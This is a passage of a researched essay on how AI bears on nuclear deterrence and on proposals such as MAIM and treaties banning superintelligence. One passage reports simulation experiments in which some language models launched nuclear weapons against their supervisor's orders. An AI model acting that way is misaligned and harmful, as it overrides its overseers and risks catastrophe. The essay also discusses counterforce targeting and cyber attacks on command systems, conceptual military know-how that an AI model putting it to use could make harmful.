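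The slow pace of weapons development explains part of the delay, but the United States also made little use of its freedom from the treaty's limits. Interceptors in space were too expensive, and 44 interceptors seemed enough to counter the small threat from North Korea. New START's inspections and regular data exchanges also reassured the United States and Russia about each other's offensive weapons. As long as the United States built less than the ABM Treaty would have allowed, its rivals had more to fear from the defences it might build later than from those it already had.

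The delay also makes it harder to attribute later events to the withdrawal. By the 2020s Russia was at war in Ukraine and China was rich enough to build whatever arsenal it wanted, and neither had much to do with the ABM Treaty. The evidence that the withdrawal had an effect is strong for START II, fairly good for Avangard and Poseidon, mixed for China, and weak for the end of New START.

The treaty would not necessarily have prevented Golden Dome either. Trump could have given six months' notice in 2025, as Bush did in 2001. But Article V would have forced him to give that notice before testing an interceptor in space, and Russia would have had a formal agreement to bargain over. China was never a party to the treaty, but the notice would at least have given it warning.

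## 2017 to 2026: whether AI could remove the vulnerability the treaty protected

The ABM Treaty closed off only one way of escaping retaliation, shooting down warheads in flight. A country can also destroy an enemy's weapons before they are fired, or cut the communications its leaders would use to order a launch. AI might help with all three. In the worked example's formula, *N*(1 − *k*) − *D*, better tracking of missiles and submarines would raise *k*, the share of an arsenal that a first strike destroys, and better missile defence would raise *D*. An attack on communications could leave the surviving warheads unused.

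The Pentagon began using machine learning to find targets in drone footage in 2017, through Project Maven. By 2018 it was also funding research on using AI to search satellite images for signs of nuclear launch preparations and to track the launchers, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) concluded that the United States and others were gaining the ability to attack nuclear forces that relied on mobility for protection.

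### Mobile launchers

Russia and China carry some of their ICBMs on large trucks. If one of these launchers can drive at 50 km/h in any direction and satellites image it every 30 minutes, then just before the next image it can be up to 25 km from its last known position, anywhere in a circle of about 1,960 square kilometres. If they image it every five minutes, the circle shrinks by a factor of 36, to about 55 square kilometres, because its area grows with the square of the time between images.

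Frequent imaging is less decisive than this suggests, because the attacker's missiles also take time to arrive. Fetter and Sankaran put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes. If the flight takes 30 minutes and the missile cannot receive new information on the way, even a sighting at the moment of launch is 30 minutes old when the warhead lands. With images every five minutes, the latest sighting before launch is at most 35 minutes old by then, and with images every 30 minutes it is at most an hour old. The last column below assumes that a warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 km, and ignores the overlap between explosions.

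| Age of the last sighting when the warhead lands | Area where the launcher could be | Warheads needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 55 sq km | 2 |
| 10 minutes | 220 sq km | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 1,960 sq km | 70 |
| 35 minutes | 2,670 sq km | 95 |
| 60 minutes | 7,850 sq km | 280 |

With 30-minute missiles, checking a launcher's position every five minutes instead of every 30 reduces the warheads needed by about two-thirds, which is useful but far less than a 36-fold gain. A launcher confined to one road is easier to hit, since about nine warheads would cover the 50 km of road it could have reached. Fetter and Sankaran similarly estimate up to a dozen warheads for a launcher on a single road and at least several dozen for one that can use many roads or leave them. At 70 warheads each, destroying 50 launchers would take 3,500, more than twice what New START allowed either side to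 deploy.

An attacker could do much better by steering its missiles in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive information after launch, because an enemy might interfere with the signal. Its warheads also cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into the flight.

Frequent images are also hard to get. Cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which coincide in about 30% of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked the 2021 weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that satellites could have photographed all four at once in only 64 hours of the year. Radar works at night and through cloud, but in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that 21 large radar satellites, costing $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build, could watch a given area only 20% to 40% of the time. Commercial radar satellites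 now cost $5 million to $10 million each, about a hundredth of the price of an additional large one, but each also covers about a hundredth as much ground. Hundreds or thousands of them could still provide persistent coverage. Until that many are in orbit, gaps of tens of minutes would let launchers move tens of kilometres unseen. The Stanton Foundation's *Stage 1 Example*, a research proposal, says pessimists have underrated this point.

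AI would mainly be used to find launchers in satellite images, because satellites already collect more images than analysts can study. Trucks far outnumber launchers, so even very accurate software could produce many false targets. The Soviet Union once worked on an ICBM disguised as an ordinary goods truck. If a country has 300,000 similar trucks and the software wrongly flags one in a thousand, it produces 300 false targets, quite possibly more than there are real ones.

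Software can also be overconfident. In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, a target-recognition program that had learned from images taken at one angle was right about 25% of the time at another, though it estimated its accuracy at 90%. AI has improved greatly since then, but a rival can also try to fool it. Researchers have shown that subtly altered images can mislead a program even when the people altering them don't know how it works. If a country kept its best deceptions for wartime, an attacker's software would have no chance to learn them beforehand.

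Cheap countermeasures may be enough to protect a country's missile launchers from a rival with better AI. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment wrote about AI and deterrence in Foreign Affairs in 2025, and discussed it that November with Luisa Rodriguez on the podcast 80,000 Hours. Lalwani suggested hanging netting over roads and building decoy launchers.

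### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Searchers mostly have to listen, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI might help by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic sensors and radar images of the sea surface, but the surface clues are weak. Fetter and Sankaran write that a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to look. A satellite could not detect any waves from a submarine moving at 5 knots 100 metres down.

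Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least 20 years, partly because sensors produce false alarms. A sensor searching a large, noisy stretch of ocean has to make thousands or millions of yes-or-no judgements an hour. If its operators set it to catch every faint signal, false alarms overwhelm them, but if they make it less sensitive, it misses quiet submarines. Better software eases this trade-off, but Stefanick doubts it will make up for quieter submarines and noisier seas.

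Submarines also move, so one can enter water the searcher has already covered. In the simplest model of a random search, the chance of finding a submarine is 1 − e^(−*t*/*T*), where *t* is the time spent searching and *T* is the time needed to sweep the whole area once. The chance is 63% when *t* equals *T* and 95% when *t* is three times as long. Even if each of six submarines has a 95% chance of being found, the chance of finding all six is 0.95⁶, or about 74%, and the searcher has to keep track of those already found while looking for the rest. Winter-Levy says one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one would be a catastrophe.

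These obstacles protect the United States more than its rivals. American submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and mostly stay near home, where ships, aircraft and mines can protect them. *China's deep difficulty* (The Strategist, 2025) argues that no other country comes close to the United States in submarine warfare, now or in the foreseeable future. But the United States had about 50 attack submarines to hunt with in 2022, down from 96 in 1985.

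Stefanick thinks new sensors will help the defender more, since a country can install them more easily in its own waters than in someone else's. That forecast assumes that both sides' technology improves at roughly the same pace, so a large and lasting American lead in AI would weaken it.

### Decoys and interceptors

AI could improve missile defence without any new interceptors. If each incoming warhead travels with nine identical-looking decoys, and operators fire four interceptors at every object, the 44 American interceptors can engage 11 objects, of which about one is a warhead. Software that recognised every decoy by comparing data from several sensors would let the operators engage 11 warheads.

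Better assignment of interceptors would help too. Firing four at once wastes some, because the first often hits. If the operators could fire one at a time, and again only after a miss, they would use about 1.75 interceptors on average (1 ÷ 0.57) for each warhead destroyed, and 44 could stop about 25. But the missile's flight lasts only half an hour, so there would seldom be time for many rounds, and 44 interceptors could stop at most 44 warheads whatever the software.

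Gains in tracking and defence would reinforce each other. Suppose China could fire 600 warheads at the United States, about as many as its entire stockpile in 2024. If an American first strike destroyed 90% of them and missile defences stopped 11 of the rest, 49 would land. If AI raised the share destroyed to 97% and the number stopped to 25, only 18 would survive the strike, and the defences could in principle stop them all. With 1,550 Russian warheads, the same improvements would cut the number landing from 144 to about 20. The 97% is an assumption, and the calculation treats averages as certainties, but the smaller arsenal is again more exposed.

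The software would have to learn what decoys look like, but the rival controls most of the data on them. The rival can hide its best decoys or, as Winter-Levy suggests, stage misleading missile tests to corrupt that data.

### Attacks on command and communications

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the systems through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. The United States has more than 150 of these systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit, and AI would not change that. Winter-Levy thinks cyber attack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten NC3, but also the hardest to assess because governments keep their weaknesses and defences secret.

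The attacker might only need to delay the warning. The United States keeps the option of launching its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads destroy them, once both satellites and radars have detected the attack. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that if Russia fired ballistic missiles at the silos around Minot, North Dakota, the president would have about 14 minutes to decide whether to launch after the radars confirmed the attack. Malicious software that delayed the radar data by 15 minutes could therefore remove that option. The United States could still retaliate with its submarines, which do not have to fire before the warheads land.

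Intruders would also need access to the network for a long time, during which the defender might discover them and assume that a nuclear attack was coming. They could not test their software on the real target. Cutting off the leadership might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

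The Pentagon is also linking more of its systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that the Pentagon's plan to combine data from all its forces and use AI to interpret it includes NC3. The links may speed up warning, but they could give an intruder more ways in.

### Fearon's case that deterrence will hold

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that even an AI far beyond human ability would probably not end mutual vulnerability. He thinks nuclear weapons transformed world politics because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea's economy is tiny next to America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. To end mutual vulnerability,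 AI would have to give its owner either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence.

A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps, and nobody could rehearse it. An air traffic system is also complicated, but its operators run it every day and fix what goes wrong. If a strike had 1,000 essential steps, each 99.9% reliable and without a back-up, they would all succeed only 37% of the time. An attacker would build in back-ups, but the AI still could not check its estimate of success against real attempts. Some information would also be unavailable to the AI. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in a closed room, even a superintelligence cannot know the choice in advance.

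Defenders could adapt as well. Fearon suggests disconnecting NC3 more thoroughly from outside networks and moving missile submarines into large lakes, such as Superior or Baikal, where enemy forces hunting them could not follow. A country facing a perfect missile defence could preserve deterrence by smuggling small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities and leaving them there, though few people would call that arrangement stable.

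Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further. In Fearon's account, Geist argues that combining all the sensor data for such a strike is computationally intractable, meaning no computer could do it in a practical amount of time. Winter-Levy is less sure, because computers often find good approximate answers to problems they cannot solve exactly, and an attacker might accept one. Geist's other argument is more convincing. AI can help people deceive as well as detect, and could become a "fog of war machine", a phrase that Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* cites. For example, a country could use it to generate hundreds of fake radio transmissions for each real one.

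Fearon makes a strong case that no leader could be sure of success, but some leaders might settle for less. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. But American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the grounds that losing two cities is much better than losing 20. The Carnegie Endowment noted in July 2026 that American strategy rests partly on the premise that "victory is possible" in a nuclear war. A government that thinks this way will want better tracking even if it never comes close to finding every weapon, and its rivals will notice its efforts.

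### The case that AI could make a disarming strike work

Govind Pimpale makes the strongest case on the other side in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* A short version appeared in June 2026 as *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Pimpale avoids much of the tracking problem by assuming a surprise attack in peacetime, when Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, their bombers at known airfields and most of their submarines in port. The attacker would have to find only the few submarines at sea. Missiles fired from close to the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while the victim's leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a reply. Missile defences would intercept any surviving missiles the victim launched.

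Pimpale sets this scenario between 2032 and 2038. It assumes that either the United States or China is well ahead in AI, and that AI does most programming and much engineering design. The assumption about programming already looks cautious. The leading country uses its advantage to make weapons and satellites far more cheaply, so it can afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. Pimpale estimates that this would take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

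Low satellite and launch costs make the price less absurd than it sounds. SpaceX builds its Starlink communication satellites for about $250,000 each, and the cost of reaching orbit has fallen from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500. At the Congressional Budget Office's ratio of 780 satellites per missile, 100,000 interceptors could engage about 128 missiles launched together. But if each interceptor lasted five years, the attacker would have to launch 20,000 a year to maintain that number, about seven times the number of satellites launched worldwide in 2023.

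Other countries would see the attacker's buildup and could respond much faster than the attacker could build. They could send launchers out of their garrisons and more submarines to sea, which would bring back the tracking problem that the surprise attack was meant to avoid. Pimpale agrees that this would make the attack much harder, but expects the side with better AI to win the contest of measure and countermeasure. That side would have to stay well ahead for years. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months, though it could grow once AI does more of the work of improving AI.

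Recent wars give the pessimists some support. In 2025 Israel badly damaged Iran's ability to fire ballistic missiles in retaliation, and Ukraine hit Russian strategic bombers at their bases with drones it had smuggled into the country. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* concludes that China's nuclear forces are much more exposed to a disarming strike than their numbers suggest. But neither the Israeli nor the Ukrainian operation disarmed its target, and neither faced missile submarines at sea.

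### Fear of a capability that may not work

An attacker would want to be nearly certain before firing, but a defender, like B in the worked example, may fire first on mere suspicion. Russia and China already appear to think they are vulnerable to American nuclear pre-emption, according to CGSR (2026), a summary of a workshop at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory.

Software could make such fears worse because much of its effect would be invisible. The large radars that the ABM Treaty limited took years to build in full view of satellites, and a vast network of ocean sensors would too. But Winter-Levy points out that the United States could secretly start using better software on images it already collects. If AI improved faster than rivals could adapt, a country might be vulnerable for a time without knowing it. Other countries might wrongly believe that such a period had begun.

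Without an agreement not to use such capabilities, a worried government has several ways to protect its second strike, most of them risky. It could let lower-ranking officers launch without orders from the top, or drive its launchers faster and accept more accidents. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that nuclear powers will move closer to hair-trigger alert and take increasingly ambiguous warnings seriously.

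AI could also automate retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response system "based on artificial intelligence". The paper also describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. The program contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviets put nuclear forces on higher readiness during a NATO exercise.

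A government that fears a rival's AI might instead attack the project developing it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues' collection, warns that leaders may act on what they expect a rival's AI to do, even if a disarming strike remains technically infeasible.

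## 2025 to 2026: proposals to keep AI projects open to sabotage

The fear that a rival will attack an AI project might also discourage a government from starting one. In March 2025 the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed a system of deterrence based on this fear, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, if the United States or China tried to dominate the other through AI, its rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since both would expect this, neither would try.

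### How the threat is supposed to work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the argument and answers its critics. A country that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond, and might find a way around their nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use the AI peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to such a lead is fully automated AI research. A country that tried this might also lose control of the resulting AI, which would give even its allies a reason to object.

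Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be fairly easy at present. The data centres that train frontier AI are so large and give off so much heat that they are hard to build underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

A worried government would begin by spying. If it found a threatening project, it could secretly degrade the training of the model, then move on to open cyberattacks, and finally destroy data centres or power stations. Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, also lists harsher steps, including assassinating researchers and setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to wreck electronics. Starting with the milder steps gives the other side time to back down.

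The proposal's supporters do not expect this to stay stable without further measures. The two governments would have to discuss which activities they would not tolerate, and find ways to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that runs consumer chatbots. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. Hendrycks and Khoja also advise against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival might see as a drastic escalation. They hope the arrangement would last some years, until the two countries could replace it with one that relied more on inspections.

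### Bunkers and submarines

That advice against hardening resembles the bargain of 1972:

| | ABM Treaty | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What each country leaves exposed | Its population | Its AI projects |
| What the rival threatens | Nuclear retaliation after an attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
| What would weaken the threat | Interceptors and the radars that guide them | Hidden, buried or hardened data centres |

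The comparison between hardened data centres and missile defences is an inference. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with mutual assured destruction, mainly as a teaching aid, but do not mention the treaty. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development. Their paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), cites the ABM Treaty as an example of the effort that went into keeping nuclear deterrence stable. It also suggests an international ban on putting data centres in bunkers or on submarines, but does not connect this ban to the treaty.

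Their suggestion is one example in a list of about 400 research questions, and they do not say how such a ban would work. It would have to cover more than physical fortification. Barnett and Scher point out that AI projects would need security strong enough to keep out terrorists and thieves but weak enough for rival governments to observe the work and interfere with it. It is hard to imagine a company designing its security this way, or a government admitting that it had asked for this.

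Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should oppose the highest standard of cybersecurity, which is meant to keep out the most capable governments. If hackers can still get in, a frightened rival has less reason to use missiles. Partial hardening could therefore be worse than none, because a data centre that is secure against hackers but not missiles leaves the rival with only violent options. Building a bunker also takes time, and a rival that saw the work begin might attack before it was finished.

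Governments and companies are under pressure to harden data centres, which a ban would prohibit. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Defense.info called this the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres, and reported that the American defence establishment was racing to harden the country's computing capacity. In June the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) urged Congress to improve protection against physical attack. A ban on hardening would require both countries to leave valuable buildings exposed to each other when they also have to worry about Iran.

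### Knowing when to attack

MAIM requires each government to recognise a bid for dominance in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, doubts that either government could do so. If China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, the Americans might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. They might also miss a real race, because progress depends on more than chips and data centres. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost far less than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. The release surprised senior American officials, although they had strong reasons to be watching.

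The stakes make such errors more dangerous. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be ten times as bad as the war an attack might start, and that an attack would certainly stop the project. Attacking then seems better than waiting once the government puts the chance that the project is a bid for dominance above 10%. If it attacks at that threshold, nine times out of ten the project will not have been a bid for dominance.

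Automated AI research, the trigger Hendrycks prefers, may also come too late. David Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that once AI systems can do the research themselves, there may be little time left to notice and respond. There may also be no clear moment to act, because AI already speeds up research and contributes a little more with each model. A country could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Inspections would help, and the original proposal says states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without inspections.

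Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. But everyone would notice a national blackout, while under MAIM, governments would have to judge how far a secret project had progressed.

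They also answer that the rival would learn from the first, mild acts of sabotage that it had gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that MAIM works even if nobody can tell who carried out the sabotage. An anonymous attack can slow a project, but the victim won't know whose objection to consider, and may think its equipment has failed.

Spying could make matters worse. Arnold notes that the access needed to monitor a rival's project is also enough to steal from it, so a government that finds an intruder cannot tell whether the other side wants reassurance or plans to steal the work.

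### What a delay is worth

Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined country. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version if someone tampers with it. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and the projects continued, but more slowly. Abecassis admits that this is a limited sample.

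Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a related objection in 2025. They argued that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as it would if the sabotage succeeded, so it may as well try. If dominance is worth 100 times what the country would lose in a failed attempt, trying is a good bet unless sabotage works more than 99% of the time. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that a prize that large would lead both countries to race even if they thought the technology was unsafe.

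By these two calculations, the more a government thinks superintelligence is worth, the less evidence it needs before attacking a rival's project and the less the threat of attack will discourage it from starting its own.

A delay can still be valuable if the race is close. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months, so six months of successful sabotage would nearly eliminate the lead. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country that protected its project against sabotage would have less to spend on research and would reveal its intentions. Delaney suggests that China could also claim to have planted malicious code in an American model. The Americans might then hesitate to use the model for military work, even if the claim was false.

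Delaney breaks the prediction that MAIM will happen into three steps, with China as the country that threatens sabotage:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage | about 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

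Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgements, but they show that a threat can be fairly plausible at every step and still probably fail.

Abecassis would move the line to steps that are easier to see and stop, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. This would restrain AI development much earlier, but it would also delay some of its benefits. Barnett and Scher note that countries could also make a breakout take longer by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as navies scrapped ships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. But if a country already had AI able to automate research, even a small number of chips might be enough for a breakout. The country might then have to delete the AI as well, which Barnett and Scher think would be hard to prove.

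### Deterrence without retaliation

The ABM Treaty protected each side's ability to retaliate, so that neither would gain by attacking first. A country that carried out a MAIM threat would be attacking first. Mazarr says in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (early 2026) that this inverts the logic of the Cold War. Wildeford and Delaney also find, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that MAIM lacks conditions that nuclear deterrence depends on, such as reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked.

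Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They say critics should not judge it by the standards of retaliation. That is fair, but it means that the decades in which nuclear deterrence held give little reason for confidence in MAIM. The comparison with Iran is not reassuring either, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to use in response to an attack, and China has hundreds.

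They also argue that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM. Governments would consider attacking a rival's project even if *Superintelligence Strategy* had never been written, and rules might make them more careful. But a government probably makes an attack more likely when it prepares for sabotage in peacetime and tells its officials that sabotage is legitimate. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that talk of bombing data centres was already taking hold in capitals around the world.

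Game theory offers some support to both sides of this dispute. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country and mutual sabotage is worth 2. A country that sabotages while the other holds back gets 4, and its victim gets 1. Whatever the other does, each country gains 1 by choosing sabotage, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. Root's model therefore supports Hendrycks's view that sabotage is the default, but both countries lose by it. Adding powerful new weapons or pre-emptive strikes to the model worsens the incentives, and so does repeated play, although it often helps cooperation in such games. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as losing control of AI or letting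 it spread.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes instead that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr concedes that neither would trust the promise alone, and recommends that the United States also learn as much as it can about foreign AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and make itself hard to hurt, including by hiding, dispersing and hardening its AI infrastructure. A MAIM regime would discourage these protective measures. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) takes a similar position, recommending more resilient AI infrastructure and defences against new AI-enabled weapons.

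The reasoning behind the treaty can support either protecting data centres or leaving them exposed, depending on whether they are more like cities, which were dangerous to defend, or missile silos, which were not. Protecting a data centre that is about to produce a decisive weapon is dangerous because the rival loses its only means of stopping that weapon. If the data centre only helps a country keep up, protecting it removes a temptation to attack.

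Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, with new discoveries taking years to turn into military power. No single moment would then justify an attack. If automated research produced a sudden leap instead, hardened data centres would protect the leader just when its rivals had most reason to fear it.

Concealing AI projects is also harder to justify than hardening them against attack. Mazarr wants the United States to learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own, but if China did the same, each would know less about the other and have more to fear. Missile silos were hard to destroy, but each superpower could count the other's from space. Data centres that were well protected but in plain view would likewise give a rival fewer surprises, though they would not give it a way to stop a project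 it considered dangerous.

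## 2023 to 2026: AI capabilities that rivals have been asked to forgo

In the ABM Treaty, two governments promised not to build nationwide missile defences. People have discussed similar promises for at least four AI capabilities: control over nuclear launch, finding a rival's retaliatory forces, automated AI research without agreed safeguards, and superintelligence. Such promises would be made in advance, whereas sabotage and hardened data centres are ways of dealing with a rival's AI project once it exists.

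Missile defences were worth banning because one side's defence endangered the other, both sides could be better off if neither had defences than if both did, and negotiators were able to define what they were banning. Of the AI capabilities that rivals have been asked to forgo, automated nuclear launch best meets these conditions, though neither government seems to want it.

### Letting a computer order a launch

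On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment in 2022, but China had not. Russia, which inherited the Perimeter system for automatic retaliation, was not part of the Lima statement. A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It did not pass, but in December 2024 Congress made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders.

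An automated launch system endangers other countries mainly because it might start a war by mistake. Fujimoto and Benz describe two sets of experiments in which researchers put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the first, all five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In the second, some of the 12 newer models launched nuclear weapons against their supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. All these models are now out of date, and a simulation is a poor guide to how a military would use a language model. But a government would need very good evidence before trusting a newer model with a launch system.

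A mistaken launch by an automated nuclear system would be a disaster for both sides, so each would probably prefer that neither had one, and would gain little by copying a rival that did. The one respectable argument for automation is that a leader who is sure that retaliation will follow even after a successful strike on the capital has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. That might appeal to a country with a small arsenal and vulnerable leaders, though better-protected bunkers and submarines would serve the same purpose with less risk.

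Requiring a human to make the decision may draw the line in the wrong place. A president with 14 minutes to decide could approve a computer's recommendation without time to question it, and that would still formally count as a human decision. The Soviet program that contributed to the war scare of 1983 never controlled a weapon. A stricter rule would cover the software that interprets warnings and proposes responses, which neither government has offered to give up.

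### Hunting a rival's retaliatory forces

Software that finds mobile launchers and submarines is the closest of the four to missile defence, since it too could threaten a rival's second strike. Yet no government has proposed banning it. Fujimoto and Benz come fairly close, favouring arms control for military AI that endangers strategic deterrence, but they think it may be too early for limits while governments are still working out what they want from the technology. For now, they see more promise in confidence-building measures, in which countries tell each other more about their military AI without giving any of it up.

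China and Russia would probably be glad if neither side had such software, but it is less clear that the United States would be. American submarines are much harder to find than Chinese or Russian ones, so the United States might gain an advantage even if all three countries had equally good software. American planners who want to limit the damage from a nuclear war also have a reason to want the software.

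Defining which capabilities are banned would be harder still. A program that finds missile launchers in satellite images can also help a country count them to verify arms control. The United States would want the same program in a war over Taiwan, to find launchers for conventional missiles. Negotiators would have more success limiting equipment and behaviour that the other side can observe, such as sensors on the seabed near its submarine bases. The 1972 ABM Treaty took this approach to missile defence by limiting radars. However, a country that gave up the seabed sensors could still improve its software in secret.

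### Automated AI research

The proposals on automated AI research are newer, and most are American. In November 2026, Democratic Representative Greg Casar described a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI) as a priority for the next Congress. The libertarian magazine Reason reported this in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

That month Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a milder proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wants a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President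 Trump, had dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further than either. Its draft agreement between governments would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient training methods, and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, because they think a feedback loop could then produce greatly superhuman AI within months or a few years.

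If such a loop is possible, one country's automated research would endanger the other by turning a small lead into a large one. But a law that bound only American companies would leave the United States more exposed to that danger. Each 90-day wait would take up to three months off the seven-month lead that Pimpale estimates, so three waits in a row could erase it unless Chinese developers waited too. The actual loss would be smaller, because a company could keep working with its older models during the wait.

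A ban on AI that builds better AI would also be hard to define, because AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies. The ban would either outlaw what they do now or need a limit on how much AI can help. Amodei's 90-day wait is easier to apply once it has started, because its length is fixed. But somebody has to decide which models are "much stronger", and OpenAI's leaders have suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text.

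### Superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a full draft treaty that would ban superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds human performance "in most or all domains", as well as AI that merely matches humans across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Because nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce such a system, the treaty would also limit training compute as a proxy. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people, including many researchers, signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public strongly supports building it.

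The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, appeared that November. Under Article I, each country would promise not to develop superintelligence by any means and to prevent anyone within its borders from doing so. Each country would also have to stop work that moves materially closer to superintelligence, since nobody knows how much more progress it would take to get there. Article I of the ABM Treaty similarly banned both a nationwide defence and the base for one.

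As in 1972, the detailed limits would do most of the work:

| | Miotti | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which AI is banned | 10²⁴ calculations | 10²⁴ calculations |
| Training compute above which rules apply | 10²¹: safeguards required | 10²²: approval and monitoring required |
| Existing models above the ban | Banned, including their use | Still allowed |

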